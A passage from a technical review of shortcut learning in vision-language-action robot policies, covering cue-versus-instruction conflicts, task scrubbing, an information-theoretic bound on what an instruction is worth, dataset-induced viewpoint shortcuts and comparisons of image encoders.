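| SmolVLA | 77.5% | 0% | 95% | 2.5% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 57.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| **Real robot, cup and towel** | | | | |
| SmolVLA | 47.5% | 27.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These are attempts, so they are weaker evidence of competence than Fang and colleagues' completed tasks. In LIBERO, for instance, an attempt counts as following the cue if the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong bowl position.

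A low shortcut rate doesn't mean that a model follows instructions. In RoboTwin, unscrubbed SmolVLA succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes when the cue and the instruction agreed. When they conflicted, it never attempted the cued task but completed the instructed one only 5 per cent of the time, which is a capability failure.

Gerigk and colleagues call susceptibility to these shortcuts "strongly architecture dependent". In LIBERO, the shortcut rate changed a lot when they swapped SmolVLA's vision-language model (its backbone) and kept the demonstrations the same. But the backbones also differ in pretraining, and some are much larger than others. A cleaner comparison is between SmolVLA and a version with the same architecture, which differs only in that its action expert starts from random weights. In RoboTwin, this change raised the shortcut rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

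The real-robot results come from one training run per condition. When cup colour was the only scene cue, the robots mostly obeyed the instruction. They obeyed it much less often when the towel was added, perhaps because a cue that covers much of the background is easier to learn than the colour of one cup.

### What task scrubbing changes

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier during training, which tries to identify the task from the average of the visual features. The classifier learns in the usual way, but its gradient reaches the visual part of the network with the sign reversed. If $L_{\text{action}}$ is the error in the robot's movements and $L_{\text{task}}$ the classifier's error, the visual part follows the gradient of

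$$L_{\text{action}}-w\,L_{\text{task}},$$

so it learns features that help with movement and make the classifier's job harder. The constant $w$ sets the balance.

New classifiers trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so scrubbing does not erase the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think it works because the features keep shifting during training, which makes the instruction the steadier guide to the task. A more direct method, penalising attention from the action expert to the image, worked for the SmolVLA models, but π0 still attempted the cued task 68 per cent of the time and π0.5 did so 79 per cent of the time.

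The demonstrations contained no example in which cue and instruction disagreed, but the researchers chose $w$ for each model partly by its success on such conflicting cases. Because this introduced some contrary evidence, the change in goal after scrubbing cannot be attributed to the changed inductive bias alone. Scrubbing was also unreliable for π0.5. In LIBERO, one of its three seeds still followed the cue about 90 per cent of the time, and average success on familiar pairings fell from 66 to 45 per cent.

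### What an instruction is worth in bits

In June 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, gave an argument for why robots ignore instructions. A demonstration has hundreds of images but only one instruction, and the images often give the instruction away. Let $v$ be the images, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. If training minimises the negative log probability of the demonstrated actions, the best possible average loss is the entropy $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a\mid v)$ for one that uses only the images. The difference between them is

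$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

Reading the instruction can therefore lower the loss by no more than the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene.

Suppose that this uncertainty is 0.1 bits, as it would be if a certain view of a drawer came with "close the drawer" 98.7 per cent of the time and "open the drawer" 1.3 per cent of the time. If the best policy that uses the instruction has an average loss of 2 bits per action, the best vision-only policy has an average loss of at most 2.1 bits. If the two instructions always call for different actions, the vision-only policy's loss is 6.3 bits higher when the instruction is "open the drawer" and about 0.02 bits higher when it is "close the drawer".

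In Gerigk and colleagues' training data, the cue fully determined the instruction, so reading the instruction could not lower the loss. In the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share a scene, the first image leaves up to $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits of uncertainty about the instruction, and the models did learn to read the instructions there. Many action experts minimise squared error rather than negative log probability, so the 0.1-bit figure would not carry over exactly to them. But if the scene determines the instruction, a vision-only policy can match the best policy under any loss.

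Xu and colleagues also claim, without proving it, that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action expert is biased towards the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler. They don't define "simpler". The bound they prove shows only that the vision-only policy is nearly as good as one that reads the instruction. A policy that reads the instruction is still at least as good, and the bound gives no reason why training should not find it.

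Their experiments suggest that the starting point matters. They first trained the action expert on images alone, then added the instructions and trained everything together. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, the success rate was 84 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without the first stage. The bound can't explain this gain, because after the first stage the instruction can still lower the loss by at most $H(\ell\mid v)$, as before. The remaining uncertainty wasn't small in these tasks either, since the target was chosen at random from four objects, which is 2 bits.

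### Following the words to the wrong place

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) casts more doubt on the vision-only account. The researchers tested six models in LIBERO and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models nearly always went to where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

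That result could mean either that the robot follows the scene or that it goes to a place it associates with the instruction. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the scene's old target. But π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had been in its own training scene. These models used the instruction as a label for a memorised location. As with the counting rule in strings of letters, the earlier test covered two candidate rules and missed a third.

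Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the scene's old task more often than this would suggest. Many of their instructions named background objects, whose locations the model may not have memorised.

In π0.5, the instruction reaches the action expert by two routes. The action expert can attend to the words directly, or to image features that already contain information from the words. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image features reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the robot still reached its target 199 times out of 200 in the original scenes.

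So π0.5 had located the moved object, but the direct route often overrode that information. Weakening the direct route and strengthening the other while the model ran, without further training, raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent on one set of tasks with moved objects. The same change would not help π0, which never reached the moved object whichever route was blocked. The two models have the same vision-language backbone, but after robot pretraining they already differed in how they attended to a named object.

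### Why large robot datasets contain such cues

Collecting ordinary robot data in many separate places pairs cues with instructions, even though nobody intends it. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, which pools over a million episodes from many sources. Most of its sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, and each tends to have its own cameras and surroundings. When three policies trained on this collection were asked in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, they consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the can came from different sub-datasets.

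Xing and colleagues describe the problem with two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the tasks in each and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the viewpoints. If task and viewpoint are independent within each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information between them in the whole collection is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)+4}.$$

With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, all four entropies are zero and $\bar I=1$, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, all equally common, every entropy is 2 bits and $\bar I=4/12$, or one third. Identifying the task now takes 3 bits. The viewpoint still provides 1 bit, because it identifies the sub-dataset an image comes from, but the robot has to get the other 2 bits from somewhere else.

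In LIBERO, more variety within sub-datasets and smaller differences between them generally made policies rely less on the shortcut. But when Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on new combinations fell to zero.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, with one object's demonstrations filmed from the left and another's from the right. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 succeeded 20 per cent of the time and had a shortcut score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, raised success to 75 per cent and cut the score to 0. The new demonstrations corrected the robot's behaviour without showing the first two objects from the other side, just as the copied statements in the grammar experiments corrected the model without containing the answer to the test.

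Kim, Kim and colleagues obtained similar results in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (September 2026). In a LIBERO test with swapped viewpoints, their baseline model never completed the instructed task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. Since it often carried out the other task, the unfamiliar view can't fully explain its failure.

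Their remedy starts with an encoder that learns to give the same output for a video clip whatever its viewpoint, background or lighting. The robot model then learns to predict this output for the next few moments. The shortcut score fell to 0.05 and success rose to 58 per cent. On a real robot, the shortcut rate fell from 47.2 per cent to zero, while success at following the command rose from 29.7 to 80.2 per cent. A version that predicted the encoder's output for the present did just as well on the real robot, with 83.3 per cent success and no shortcuts, so removing the shortcut there did not require predicting future outputs.

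### Swapping the image encoder

Xing and colleagues also found the viewpoint shortcut in a convolutional policy, a Diffusion Policy with a ResNet-18. But this policy took no instruction, and they deliberately used different settings for each model, so its scores don't show whether convolution helps or hurts.

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, changing one part of a simulated robot policy at a time. The camera's position varied at random in both training and testing. The score is the average of how far the robot opened a cabinet, relative to an expert, and its success rates on two other tasks.

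| Version of the policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full policy: DINOv2 with attention across cameras | 63.5 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 61.5 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 58.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.2 |
| Full policy, but positions encoded by place in the image | 44.1 |
| Full policy, but features pooled into one vector | 39.7 |

The convolutional encoder came last of the four, but only by 1.7 to 6.3 points, and on the cabinet it slightly beat both versions of DINOv2 without attention across cameras. The way the policy encoded positions mattered far more than the choice of encoder. The full policy gives every image patch its location relative to the robot, which stays meaningful when the camera moves. Pooling hurt performance the most, presumably because gripping a handle requires its exact location, although pooling had helped agents in the Procgen games.

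In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared ResNet-50 encoders with vision transformers of similar size, pretrained in the same way. They froze the encoders, trained the same small network on top of each, and then, in simulation, changed the lighting or textures, or added distracting objects. The transformer was much more robust in two of three matched pairs and about equally robust in the third. Shape bias was a promising predictor of robustness among the ResNets but not among the transformers. For the transformers, the better predictor was how well their attention separated objects from the background.

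Whether an encoder is fine-tuned can matter as much as its type. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) tried two ResNets and a vision transformer in the same policy and found that frozen pretrained encoders did poorly, while fine-tuned ones did best. *X-IL* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuned ResNets beat a frozen CLIP encoder, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture because only the ResNets were fine-tuned. On real robots, *Patch Policy* reports that a policy with DINOv2 features fully inserted a cable in 70 per cent of 20 trials and one with a ResNet-18 did so in 35 per cent, but the two also differed in pretraining and in how they generated actions.

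These encoder comparisons all measure success at the intended task, not which task the robot attempted when it failed. Gerigk and colleagues' cup experiment would show which task the robot attempted, because it uses a different arm for each one, but nobody seems to have run the experiment with a convolutional encoder.
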